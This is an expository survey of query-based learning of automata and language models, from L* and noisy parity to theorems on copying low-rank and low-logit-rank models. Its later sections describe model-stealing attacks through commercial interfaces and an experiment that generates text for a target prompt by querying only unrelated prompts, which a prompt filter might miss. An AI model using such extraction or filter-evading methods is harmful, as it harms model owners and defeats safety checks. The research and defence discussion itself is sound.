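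Even this approximation is NP-hard when restricted to a finite set of words. The proof encodes a logical formula in the network, so that finding a word with an unusual value amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, the argument extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision, so this result, unlike the undecidability theorem, applies to networks that people use. It is a worst-case result, so a particular trained network may be much easier to compare.

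### Two readings of a large automaton

When L* returns a huge automaton or never finishes, the network may have failed to generalise, or a DFA may be the wrong kind of model for it. Weiss and colleagues tend to suspect the first, in which case the extra states record the network's mistakes. Failure to generalise was clearly part of the problem for the network that accepted email addresses without an @. The second explanation applies to an LSTM that counts correctly to 256, which has learned the rule well but still takes a DFA at least 514 states to match.

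Rules that compare numbers can have the same effect as counting. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, consider networks that classify sequences of numbers. One example rule recognises a rising market by checking that each peak and each trough in a price series is higher than the one before. A register automaton, which can store numbers and compare them with later ones, expresses this rule with four states and three registers, for the last trough, the last peak and the previous price. With 100 price levels, the three registers could hold a million combinations of values, which a DFA could record only in its states.

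The automaton's size doesn't show which reading is right, but how it grows gives a hint. For aⁿbⁿ, raising the limit on n by one adds exactly two states, whereas isolated mistakes would add states irregularly.

A better test is to extract a small model of a richer kind, such as a counter machine, a grammar or a register automaton, from short words and compare it with the network on longer words not used in the extraction. If the small model keeps predicting the network's outputs while the best DFA has to keep growing, the DFA was the wrong kind of model. If the network's outputs differ from the small model's and are also wrong for the intended language, the network has failed to generalise. For aⁿbⁿ, the three-state counter machine predicts the LSTM's outputs up to n = 256 but mispredicts the GRU's at n = 39. The same LSTM can therefore need a richer model than a DFA up to n = 256 and fail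 to generalise beyond that.

Yellin and Weiss's experiments don't quite amount to this test, because they compared their grammars with the intended languages and not with the networks' answers on longer words. The test words must also include some that the richer model rejects, because da Silva and Yovine's transformer would have passed a test that used only balanced words.

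## L* with exact conditional probabilities

The guarantees for language models so far either cover one prediction at a time or require the model to match a small deterministic automaton exactly. An HMM usually has no such automaton, because the probabilities of its hidden states can differ after every history. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (2023) that a learner who can query conditional probabilities can still copy any HMM efficiently. They were partly motivated by noisy parity, a problem that makes HMMs hard to learn from samples but is easy for a learner who can choose the history.

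### Noisy parity

In the noisy parity problem, the learner must find a secret set of positions in a word of T − 1 bits. Each sample consists of T − 1 fair random bits followed by a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the secret positions are 1, and 0 otherwise, but it is flipped with some probability α below 1/2.

Without noise, the problem is easy. Each sample is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the secret set from slightly more than T samples. But elimination adds equations together, so errors in the labels accumulate. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a sum of ten equations is correct only 50.05% of the time.

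*Algorithmic Polarization for Hidden Markov Models* (2018) notes that a number of samples proportional to the length of the word determines the secret set, but that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it. With 100 bits, there are 2^100 sets to try. The conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists comes from Michael Kearns's work on learning from noisy data, according to Mossel and Roch's *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (2006). *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) states a stronger version: with 5% noise and k bits, even telling the labels apart from coin flips would take time 2^Ω(k/log k), which is nearly exponential. This is still a conjecture, but researchers still rely on it, for instance in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026).

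An HMM with 4T states can generate these samples. Its hidden state records the position, the bit to emit there, and the parity of the secret bits emitted so far, which gives four states per position. Mossel and Roch need only four states in total because they allow a different transition matrix at each position. At the last position, the bit to emit equals the recorded parity with probability 1 − α. An algorithm that learned every HMM from samples in polynomial time would therefore solve noisy parity.

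Mossel and Roch attribute the difficulty to the matrices in their version, which all have determinant 0 and rank 2. An invertible matrix preserves all the information about the previous state, a matrix of rank 1 preserves none, and these matrices preserve part of it. Mossel and Roch gave a polynomial-time algorithm for HMMs whose determinants are not too close to 0. The spectral method of Hsu and co-authors has a similar condition. That method fails here because it uses only the first three symbols, which are fair coin flips whatever the secret set is (if T is greater than 3).

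A learner that can choose the history needs only T − 1 questions. For each position, it asks for the probability that the label is 1 after a history with a 1 in that position and 0s everywhere else. This probability is 1 − α if the position is secret and α if it isn't.

This also works if the learner receives sampled labels instead of probabilities, because she can repeat each question and take the majority label. With 100 positions and a quarter of the labels wrong, 74 labels per position are enough to find the whole set with 99% confidence. Each of these histories has probability 2^−100, so random samples would almost never contain them. The trick is specific to parity, as Kakade and colleagues point out, but their algorithm works for any distribution with a certain linear structure.

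### The rank of a distribution

For a distribution over sequences of a fixed length T, each t defines a table with a row for every history h of t symbols and a column for every future f of at most T − t symbols. The entry in row h and column f is Pr[f | h], the probability that f comes next after h. The rank of the distribution is the largest rank of any of these tables.

Dividing the row of h in the Hankel matrix of prefix probabilities by the probability of h gives the table's row of conditional probabilities for h. Dividing rows by non-zero numbers doesn't change the rank. If h has probability 0, its row has to be set by convention.

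An HMM with S hidden states has rank at most S. Once we know the current hidden state s, the history tells us nothing more about the future, so

Pr[f | h] = Σ_s Pr[s | h] × Pr[f | s].

Every row is therefore a weighted sum of the same S rows, one for each hidden state. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) describes low rank in general as the ability to summarise any history by a few numbers, such that the probability of any future is a linear function of those numbers.

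The rank can be far smaller than the number of hidden states, because the definition of rank allows negative weights and the formula above does not. Noisy parity has 4T states but rank at most 2. Kakade and colleagues state a bound of 2T, but their proof supports the smaller bound. It shows that two histories of the same length have equal rows whenever their secret bits have the same parity, so each table has at most two different rows.

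A learner that groups equal rows can't exploit low rank in general, because even an HMM with two hidden states may have 2^t different rows for histories of length t.

### The algorithm

Kakade and colleagues give the learner an exact conditional probability oracle, which returns Pr[f | h] for any history h and any future f she chooses that reaches the end of the sequence. She can compute the probability of a shorter future f by dividing Pr[fg | h] by Pr[g | hf], where g is any ending that is possible after hf. She can also draw random sequences from the distribution.

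For each length t, the learner keeps a set B_t of representative histories and a set Λ_t of test futures. The matrix P_t, which is always square and invertible, has a row for each history h in B_t, a column for each future f in Λ_t, and entries Pr[f | h]. At the start, each B_t contains only the history of t zeros, and for t < T, each Λ_t contains a single symbol that can follow that history. At length T, the only test future is the empty one, which has probability 1.

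To move from one length to the next, she needs an operator A_{o,t} for each symbol o. She finds it by solving

A_{o,t} P_{t+1} = P_{o,t},

where P_{o,t} contains the values Pr[of | h] for h in B_t and f in Λ_{t+1}. Each row of A_{o,t} expresses what follows a representative history and the symbol o in terms of the representative histories that are one symbol longer. (Kakade and colleagues put histories in columns, so their matrices are the transposes of these.)

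Her prediction for a history x₁…x_t is the product

A_{x₁,0} A_{x₂,1} … A_{x_t,t−1} P_t,

a row with one number for each test future f, which should equal Pr[x₁…x_t f]. At t = T, the row is a single number, the predicted probability of the whole sequence. If the representative histories span all the rows at every length, every prediction is exact. The learner then needs only 2T matrices of at most r × r numbers to describe a distribution over 2^T sequences.

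She improves the two sets in a loop:

1. Query the entries of the matrices and solve for the operators.
2. Draw random sequences. For each length t, compare the predictions for their first t symbols with the true probabilities, on all the test futures in Λ_t.
3. If everything agrees, stop and output the operators.
4. Otherwise, take a history with a wrong prediction and find a position τ where the prediction for x₁…x_τ is right on every test future, but the prediction for x₁…x_{τ+1} is wrong on some test future λ.
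5. Add x₁…x_τ to B_τ and x_{τ+1}λ to Λ_τ, and go back to step 1.

Step 4 always succeeds because the prediction for the empty history is right by construction and the one for the counterexample is wrong. Step 5 raises the rank of P_τ by one because, as in weighted-automaton learning, the only coefficients that fit the old test futures give the wrong value for the new one.

Kakade and colleagues conclude that there are at most rT counterexamples. A slightly tighter bound is (r − 1)(T − 1), because every length starts at rank 1 and lengths 0 and T stay there.

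### A worked case

Let x₁ and x₂ be fair bits, and let x₃ equal x₁ with probability 3/4. This is noisy parity with T = 3, a single secret position and α = 1/4, so (r − 1)(T − 1) is 2.

At the start, the representative histories are the empty one, 0, 00 and 000, and the test future is 0 at every length below 3, so each operator is a single number. For instance, A_{0,1} must satisfy A_{0,1} × Pr[0 | 00] = Pr[00 | 0]. Since Pr[0 | 00] is 3/4 and Pr[00 | 0] is 3/8, A_{0,1} is 1/2. The other equations give 1/2 for either symbol in the first two positions, 3/4 for a final 0 and 1/4 for a final 1. The learner has seen only what happens after zeros, so its hypothesis makes x₃ equal to 0 with probability 3/4 regardless of x₁.

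Suppose one of the random sequences starts with 10. For the history 10 and the test future 0, the hypothesis predicts 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, but the true probability of 100 is 1/16. For the shorter history 1, the hypothesis correctly predicts Pr[10] = 1/4. The prediction therefore first fails in the step from length one to length two, and the learner adds the history 1 and the test future 00 at length one.

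| History | Test future 0 | Test future 00 (new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 (new) | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The histories 0 and 1 were indistinguishable on the old test future, but they differ on the new one, and neither history's row is a multiple of the other's.

The second hypothesis gives 100 the correct probability, but length two still has only one representative history, 00, and one test future, 0. The probability of a 0 after 10 is 1/4, a third of what it is after 00. The learner therefore assumes that every future is a third as likely after 10 as after 00, and gives a final 1 after 10 the probability 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, although the true value is 3/4. If the sequence 101 appears in the sample, she finds that she predicted 1/48 for it instead of 3/16. Her predictions for 1 and 10 were right on all their test futures, so she adds the history 10 and the test future 1 at length two, which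 makes the third hypothesis exactly right.

| Sequences (x₂ is 0 or 1) | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000, 010 | 3/16 each | 3/16 each | 3/16 each |
| 001, 011 | 1/16 each | 1/16 each | 1/16 each |
| 100, 110 | 3/16 each | 1/16 each | 1/16 each |
| 101, 111 | 1/16 each | 1/48 each | 3/16 each |
| Sum over all eight | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

### The theorem

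Kakade and colleagues prove that the algorithm can approximate any distribution of rank r over length-T sequences of 0s and 1s. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, it runs in time polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a compact description of a distribution within total variation distance ε of the true one. They restrict the theorem to two symbols for simplicity, because they regard it as a warm-up for the harder case in which the learner receives only samples.

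The random sequences in step 2 replace the equivalence query, as in Angluin's random test. With high probability, a hypothesis that passes is exactly right on nearly all histories, weighted by their probability.

That alone doesn't bound the total variation distance, because the predictions may not form a probability distribution. The predictions of the second hypothesis above, for example, add up to 2/3. Kakade and colleagues repair the predictions one symbol at a time. After each history, they use the hypothesis to compute the probability of only one of the two symbols, replace a value below 0 with 0 and a value above 1 with 1, and give the remaining probability to the other symbol. In the worked example, this repair turns the second hypothesis into the correct distribution. The algorithm needs another counterexample only because it compares the unrepaired products.

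The last step extends the error bound from single symbols to whole sequences. Let η bound the average error in the probability of each next symbol, averaged over histories drawn from the true distribution. The total variation distance between the true and repaired distributions over sequences of T symbols is then at most (T + 1)η. Each new symbol adds its own error but can't amplify the error from the shorter history, because the repaired probabilities always add up to 1. For sequences of 100 symbols, an average error of 0.0001 gives a distance of at most about 1%.

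The proof uses on the order of rT⁵ log(Tr/δ)/ε² random sequences. This is probably more than necessary, because the learner stops only if it finds no disagreement, and for such a test Angluin's argument gives a sample size that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

Like Angluin's random test, the theorem guarantees little about rare histories. The learner may query any history, but it looks for errors only on histories sampled from the distribution.

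A more serious restriction is that the oracle's answers must be exact and the distribution must have exactly low rank. The learner checks whether her predictions equal the oracle's answers, so if the oracle rounded them, nearly every sampled sequence could look like a counterexample. A trained network is also unlikely to have exactly low rank, even if a low-rank distribution approximates it well.

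### Ancestry and resemblance

The table matches the parts of this algorithm with those of L* and of the learners for weighted automata. In the first column, n is the number of states of the minimal DFA.

| | L* | Weighted automata | Exact conditional probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | regular language | function whose Hankel matrix has rank r | distribution of rank r over sequences of length T |
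| Answer to a query | yes or no | the value f(w) | Pr[f \| h] |
| Rows kept | upper prefixes | prefixes with independent rows | representative histories, one set per length |
| Columns kept | suffixes | suffixes | test futures, one set per length |
| A row is new if | it equals no upper row | it is no weighted sum of upper rows | it is no weighted sum of representative rows |
| Transitions | from the row of s to the row of sa | one matrix per letter | one matrix per symbol and length |
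| Source of counterexamples | equivalence query | equivalence query | random sequences |
| Most counterexamples possible | n − 1 | r | (r − 1)(T − 1) |
| Result | exact | exact | within ε, with probability 1 − δ |

Kakade and colleagues call their algorithms generalisations of L* and cite Angluin's 1987 paper. The connection is clear when a DFA with n states is turned into a distribution over words of length T. The first T − 1 bits are random, and the last is 1 if the DFA accepts them and 0 if it doesn't. The future depends only on the DFA's current state, so the rank is at most n. Asking for the probability that the last bit is 1, given the others, is a membership query. On this distribution, the algorithm learns which words the DFA accepts, as L* with random tests does, but only for words of length T − 1.

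Kakade and colleagues credit the operators to Jaeger's observable operator models. But their 2023 conference paper and its 2024 revision cite neither Bergadano and Varricchio's *Learning Behaviors of Automata from Multiplicity and Equivalence Queries* (1996) nor the simpler algorithm that Beimel and colleagues published in 2000. Balle and Mohri describe the 1996 result as an extension of Angluin's algorithm to weighted automata over any field, so two separate lines of work descend from L*.

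This algorithm closely resembles the one from 2000, since both get a new row and a new column from a counterexample in the same way. One could even run the older algorithm on the function that gives the probability of each prefix and is 0 on words longer than T. The Hankel matrix of this function has rank at most r(T + 1), so the learner would still need only polynomially many queries. In the exact setting, the 2023 theorem mainly adds the argument that random checks lead to a small total variation distance. Conditional probabilities become far more important when the answers are samples.

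*Learning Probabilistic Automata and Markov Chains via Queries* (Tzeng, 1992) is an even earlier result, missing from both reference lists. It extends L* to what it calls Markov chains. Their next state depends only on the current state and the symbol generated, so they are PDFAs, except that they never stop. The learner can ask for the exact probability of any string and can make equivalence queries. Dividing the probability of x0 by that of x gives the probability of a 0 after x. Tzeng's algorithm uses this ratio in place of the yes-or-no answer to a membership query, otherwise follows L*, and runs in polynomial time.

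He also proved that neither query is enough alone. For exact-probability queries, the proof uses a machine with n states that encodes a password of n − 1 bits. Each correct bit leads one state further, a wrong bit leads back to the start, and the next bit is biased only in the last state. For n = 41, there are 2^40 possible passwords, and asking for the probability of a string of 1,000 bits rules out at most 961 of them.

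Tzeng used linear algebra to learn a second class of machines, which move at random to one of several possible next states as they read a string. The learner can ask for the probability of each hidden state after any string it chooses. It searches through strings in order of length and keeps a string only if its vector of state probabilities is linearly independent of those already kept. The learner then solves for transition probabilities that fit the answers. This is the same search for a basis, but it requires a teacher who can see the hidden states, whereas Kakade and colleagues' learner needs only the probabilities of observable futures, which a language model can supply.

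## Copying language models from conditional samples

Someone using a language model through a chat interface can choose the start of a text and get a random continuation, but usually can't get the exact probability of a given continuation. Kakade and colleagues model this weaker access as a conditional sampling oracle. The learner chooses a history h, and the oracle samples a future f, which runs to the end of the sequence, with probability Pr[f | h].

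### What breaks when the answers are random

The algorithm for exact probabilities tests whether the learner's predictions equal the true probabilities. A learner who has only samples can't run this test. Even after she samples 10,000 continuations of the same history, her estimate of a probability near 1/2 is typically off by about 0.005, so a correct prediction will almost never equal her estimate exactly.

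Long futures make this worse. In noisy parity with 90 fair bits still to come, the learner will almost never see the same future twice. She can estimate the probability of a chosen future one symbol at a time, by extending the history and sampling again. But a full row of the table has an entry for every possible future, so it is too long to write down. Choosing a few columns no longer solves the problem, because if the resulting block is close to a matrix of lower rank, noise in its entries can ruin the operators, as in spectral learning.

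The errors also compound, because the copy predicts a sequence by multiplying one estimated operator per symbol. If each step enlarged the existing error by 10%, the error would grow almost 14,000-fold over 100 symbols.

### A small table that samples can fill

Kakade and colleagues take a random sample of histories of each length as the basis. For basis histories b₁, …, bₙ, let d(f) be the average of the probabilities Pr[f | bᵢ]. Instead of the exponentially long rows, the learner works with an n × n matrix whose entry for bᵢ and bⱼ is

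Σ_f Pr[f | bᵢ] × Pr[f | bⱼ] / d(f).

This is the average, over futures drawn from d, of the product of the ratios Pr[f | bᵢ]/d(f) and Pr[f | bⱼ]/d(f). Both ratios lie between 0 and n, however long the future is. To estimate an entry, the learner picks a basis history at random, asks for a continuation f, and estimates the two ratios symbol by symbol. It repeats this for many futures and averages the products. The ratios are hard to estimate when f contains a very unlikely symbol, but such futures contribute little to the average, and the algorithm tests for them and discards them.

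Noisy parity shows how much the division by d(f) helps. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and k fair bits remain before the label. The basis contains one history with an even number of 1s in the secret positions and one with an odd number. Every future has probability 3/4 × 2^−k after one of them and 1/4 × 2^−k after the other. The smaller singular value of the original two-row table is 2^(−k/2)/2, which for k = 90 is about 1.4 × 10^−14, far too small to detect in noisy estimates. Dividing by d(f) turns the two probabilities into 3/2 and 1/2 for every k, so the rescaled matrix is always [[1.25, 0.75], [0.75, 1.25]], with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5.

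To get the operators, the learner expresses each basis history, extended by one symbol, in terms of the basis histories of the next length. She estimates the corresponding sums for the extended history and solves for the coefficients by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. She also drops directions in which the rescaled matrix has small eigenvalues, much as a spectral learner drops small singular values.

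Most of the proof deals with how errors grow when the estimated operators are multiplied. Bounding the size of each operator's error is not enough, because the total variation distance is a sum over exponentially many sequences. Kakade and colleagues show that each error is a small weighted sum of the coefficient vectors of real histories, plus a part that the exact operators would ignore. In effect, the estimated operator puts slightly too much or too little probability on some histories. The exact operators preserve total probability, so they don't amplify such errors. If ε bounds each operator's error in this sense, the total variation distance is at most 2OTε for O symbols and sequences of length T.

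### Fidelity

The resulting algorithm runs in time polynomial in the rank, T, O, the inverse of the allowed error and 1/Δ*, where Δ* is the "fidelity" of the distribution. The definition of fidelity uses the rescaled matrix for all histories of a given length, with each history weighted by its probability. The distribution has fidelity Δ* if, at every length, some basis of at most 1/Δ* histories makes the smallest non-zero eigenvalue at least Δ*.

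High fidelity means that every independent way histories differ shows up clearly in random samples, so a random sample of histories is a good basis with high probability. The proof uses a sample whose size grows with 1/Δ*⁸. For a fidelity of 0.1, that is 100 million histories per length, before constant and logarithmic factors.

The condition covers the main cases that researchers knew how to handle, and the standard hard one:

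- Noisy parity needs only two basis histories per length, and its fidelity depends on the noise but not on T.
- For HMMs whose transition and emission matrices have full rank, single symbols give a basis. The fidelity depends on the smallest singular value of the matrix of symbol pairs, which also appears in the sample bound of Hsu and co-authors.
- Some HMMs have more states than symbols but reveal their state through short sequences. For a class that earlier work had shown to be learnable, the fidelity shrinks only polynomially with the number of states.

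One version of the combination lock generates 40 fair bits and then a final bit that is also fair, except that it is always 1 after one secret 40-bit word. The secret word has probability 2^−40, so the fidelity is at most 2^−39 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Yet a learner who never found the word and treated all 41 bits as fair would be within total variation distance 2^−41 of the true distribution.

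This suggests that the learner could ignore directions with small eigenvalues. Kakade and colleagues thought so too, but they didn't know whether what remains after dropping them still has low rank in general. They had no evidence that low-fidelity distributions are hard to learn, and posed as an open problem whether an efficient algorithm can learn every low-rank distribution from conditional samples.

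Like L*, the algorithm stores a few prefixes and works out where each one-letter extension leads. It needs no counterexamples, because random histories already form a basis. An appendix gives an L*-style search that finds a basis without assuming high fidelity, so that assumption is needed only to control the errors.

### Combinations with small coefficients

Liu and Moitra solved the open problem in November 2024. Their algorithm copies any low-rank distribution from conditional samples, with no condition on fidelity.

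The first step is to make the oracle's answers consistent. When the learner first needs the next-symbol distribution after some history, it estimates the distribution from samples and stores the estimate, which it reuses whenever that history comes up again. Multiplying the stored probabilities along a sequence gives its exact probability under some distribution close to the true one. The exact algorithm would still fail, because this nearby distribution is only approximately low-rank.

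The choice of basis also matters, because large coefficients magnify errors in the rows. In the table for counting a's, if the basis consists of the rows of ε and a, the row for 100 a's is −99 times the first plus 100 times the second, so an error of 0.01 in the row of a becomes an error of 1. If no prefix has more than 100 a's, the rows of ε and of 100 a's are a better basis. The row for j a's is then (1 − j/100) times the first plus j/100 times the second, and no coefficient exceeds 1.

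A barycentric spanner is a set of rows from which every other row can be written as a linear combination with coefficients between −1 and 1. One always exists among finitely many rows, because the basis rows that span the largest possible volume form one. If some other row needed a coefficient above 1 in absolute value, swapping it for the basis row with that coefficient would give a larger volume, which is a contradiction.

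Liu and Moitra find an approximate spanner among polynomially many random histories, using sampled futures weighted similarly to those of Kakade and colleagues. The spanner may miss very rare histories, but these hardly affect the total variation distance, so the algorithm still works on the lock.

For each length, the learner stores information about at most S histories, where S is the rank, and about their one-symbol extensions. The histories correspond to the upper rows of an L* table and the extensions to the lower rows, but the learner doesn't compute fixed transitions between them.

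### A correction at every token

To generate text, the copy keeps a list of coefficients that expresses the current history in terms of stored histories. After each new token, it re-expresses the result in the basis for the next length. Doing this with fixed matrices can make the coefficients, and the errors in them, grow exponentially.

The copy could instead replace its estimate with the nearest combination that has small coefficients, since the true distribution is close to such a combination. But when distance is the sum of absolute differences, the replacement can be up to twice as far from the true distribution as the original estimate was. Doubling the error at each of 100 tokens would multiply it by about 10^30.

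Relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) doesn't have this problem. The relative entropy from a distribution z to a distribution w is Σ_f z(f) log(z(f)/w(f)). Let K be a convex set of distributions, such as the set of all distributions that can be formed with small coefficients, and let w* be the member of K that minimises the relative entropy to w. Then for every z in K, the relative entropy from z to w* is no larger than that from z to w. Replacing w with w* therefore never increases the relative entropy from the true distribution, even though we don't know which member of K that is. Each token then adds a small error to the total instead of multiplying it.

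The theorem covers any distribution of rank S over sequences of T symbols from an alphabet of size O. For any η between 0 and 1, the algorithm's query count and running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, it produces a distribution within total variation distance η of the original. The copy can generate any number of samples without further queries, but it solves an optimisation problem for every token. Liu and Moitra point to this as a case where extra computation during generation provably helps.

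They call the result "model stealing" because the access resembles a paying customer's. A company keeps the weights secret and sells completions, and the customer uses the completions to build a replica of the model's behaviour, without learning its weights. The owner could use the same procedure to transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one, and others could use it to look for vulnerabilities, since copies often inherit them.

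### Why real models need a different table

Modern language models don't have low rank in this sense. If we sample several histories from a model, hardly any future has a noticeable probability after more than one of them. For example, the same paragraph is unlikely to follow both a recipe and a court judgment. The rows of the table therefore barely overlap, so none of them is close to a weighted sum of the others.

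Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, proposed using logarithms instead. They define the logit of a token as its log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary. Their table has a row for each history h and a column for each pair of a future f and a token z, and the entry is the logit of z after hf. The rank of this table is the model's logit rank. Unlike the table of probabilities, this table gives weight to the model's predictions after futures that the model would almost never produce.

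Low rank is unsurprising for the next token, because a language model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a fixed matrix. The rank can't exceed the length of that vector. The architecture doesn't guarantee low rank for longer futures.

A model has logit rank at most d exactly when it is equivalent to an input-switched affine network, a simple recurrent network introduced in 2017. The network multiplies a state vector of d numbers by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position. Another matrix turns the state into logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The network is therefore a weighted automaton with a softmax at the output. For noisy parity, a state of one number is enough. This number starts at 1, changes sign whenever a secret position contains a 1, and determines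 the logits of the label. Learning such models from random samples is therefore presumably as hard as learning noisy parity.

To test the idea on real models, Golowich and colleagues built tables from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping 50 likely tokens per future. For OLMo-7b, an open model with about seven billion parameters, the quality of the best low-rank approximation barely depended on the table's size. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early on. The tables are only loosely low rank, though, because their singular values fall off as a power law with exponent 0.54. Each doubling of the rank adds only slightly less to the share of the table captured than the previous doubling did.

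The approximation was still good enough to generate text in an experiment with the smaller OLMo-1b. The researchers expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, then generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on those other prompts. The text was coherent, and the token probabilities used to generate it were closer to the model's own than those of earlier training checkpoints were. A filter that checks prompts for forbidden requests might miss this kind of attack.

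### Learning from logits

The October paper gave an efficient algorithm for learning models of exactly low logit rank. Six weeks later, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extended the guarantee to models whose logit tables are only approximately low rank. Its learner can query a logit oracle, which takes any sequence and returns the log probabilities of all possible next tokens.

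As before, the learner keeps a basis of histories with bounded coefficients. But random futures no longer make good test columns, because differences that don't show up in samples can matter once the learner combines rows. Suppose there are two tokens, with logits 100 and 0 after one history and 100 and 50 after another. Samples after the two histories look the same, since the first token comes up practically every time. But a weighted sum may shrink the logits to a hundredth of their size, which gives the first token a probability of 73% after the first history and 62% after the second.

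The learner instead chooses futures in response to her own mistakes:

1. Start with a few test futures at each position and build a basis of histories from random samples.
2. Draw fresh sequences from the model and compute the copy's coefficients along each of them.
3. Check whether the resulting relations between rows also hold on longer pieces of these sequences.
4. If one fails by more than a tolerance, add the future that exposed it to the test set and start again.

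This brings back the counterexample loop of L*. In the exact setting, each counterexample raised the rank by one. Here the answers are approximate, so a new future might lie almost in the span of the old ones. The elliptical potential lemma limits the number of counterexamples to roughly d per position, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Liu and Moitra's correction step doesn't work here because turning a combination of logits into a distribution requires exponentiation, after which the optimisation problem is no longer convex. The new algorithm solves a linear program at each token. This recomputes the coefficients for all positions so far and keeps each one within a fixed bound, so small coefficients at one position can't grow into large ones later.

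A further difficulty is that approximate low rank limits only the average error over typical histories and futures, while a learner that chooses its own queries might query very atypical ones. Golowich and colleagues point out that Liu and Moitra's algorithm could do this. Their own algorithm queries only sequences that join the beginning of one random sample to a later piece of another, with an arbitrary token at the join. The definition of approximate logit rank averages over sequences of this form.

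### The distance to deployed models

They describe the result as the first end-to-end learning guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models. The assumption matches their measurements in form, but the assumed and measured values are far apart.

They measured the average error of low-rank approximations for OLMo2-1b, an open model with about one billion parameters, using 4,000 histories and futures of up to 20 tokens. Between rank 5 and rank 500, the error fell roughly as d^−0.1, where d is the rank. Multiplying the rank by 100 reduced the error by only about 37%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem gives no useful guarantee unless the error is smaller than about d^−9.5, even before accounting for sequence length and vocabulary. At rank 500, d^−0.1 is 0.54 and d^−9.5 is about 2 × 10^−26.

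Longer sequences and larger vocabularies make the requirement much stricter. For sequences of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and rank 100, the theorem requires an average error below about 10^−100. For a total variation distance of 0.1, the bound on the number of queries is about 10^57. As it stands, the theorem guarantees nothing about OLMo2-1b. The authors didn't try to make these worst-case bounds practical, and they ask whether the dependence on the rank is necessary at all.

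The algorithm may work better than its guarantee. A simplified version learned a model of logit rank 4,000 from TinyStories-8M, a network with eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. After the prompt "Once upon a time", the copy introduced a baby bear and continued, "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper." The sentence is mostly grammatical but doesn't make sense. Two short samples like this show that the copy learned something about the language, but not how close it is to the original. The copy also isn't obviously simpler than the original. Written as an input-switched affine network, it would need 16 million numbers for the update matrix of one token at one position, twice the number of parameters in the original network.

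None of these papers copies a deployed frontier model. The two on low-rank distributions contain theorems and no experiments, and the two on logits used small open models. Researchers have extracted much less from commercial systems. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Carlini and co-authors that recovers the last layer's matrix and the size of the hidden vector through a commercial interface. Liu and Moitra also cite attacks that recover the decoding algorithm or hidden prompts.

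Many interfaces reveal less than a full logit oracle, which returns a number for every token in the vocabulary. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) presents an attack that steals parameters from interfaces that reveal only the ranking of the tokens, and finds that returning just the top few tokens is an effective defence.

If an interface returns only samples, the learner can estimate the logits by counting how often each token appears, but an unlikely token may take an enormous number of queries to appear even once. Some interfaces let users raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits, to make rare tokens more common. With a high enough temperature, the learner can estimate the logits from polynomially many samples. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether ordinary samples are enough for models of low logit rank. Proving that they are enough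 would probably be hard, because it could also give an efficient way to learn the sign of a weighted sum of parities from membership queries, which appears to be an open problem.
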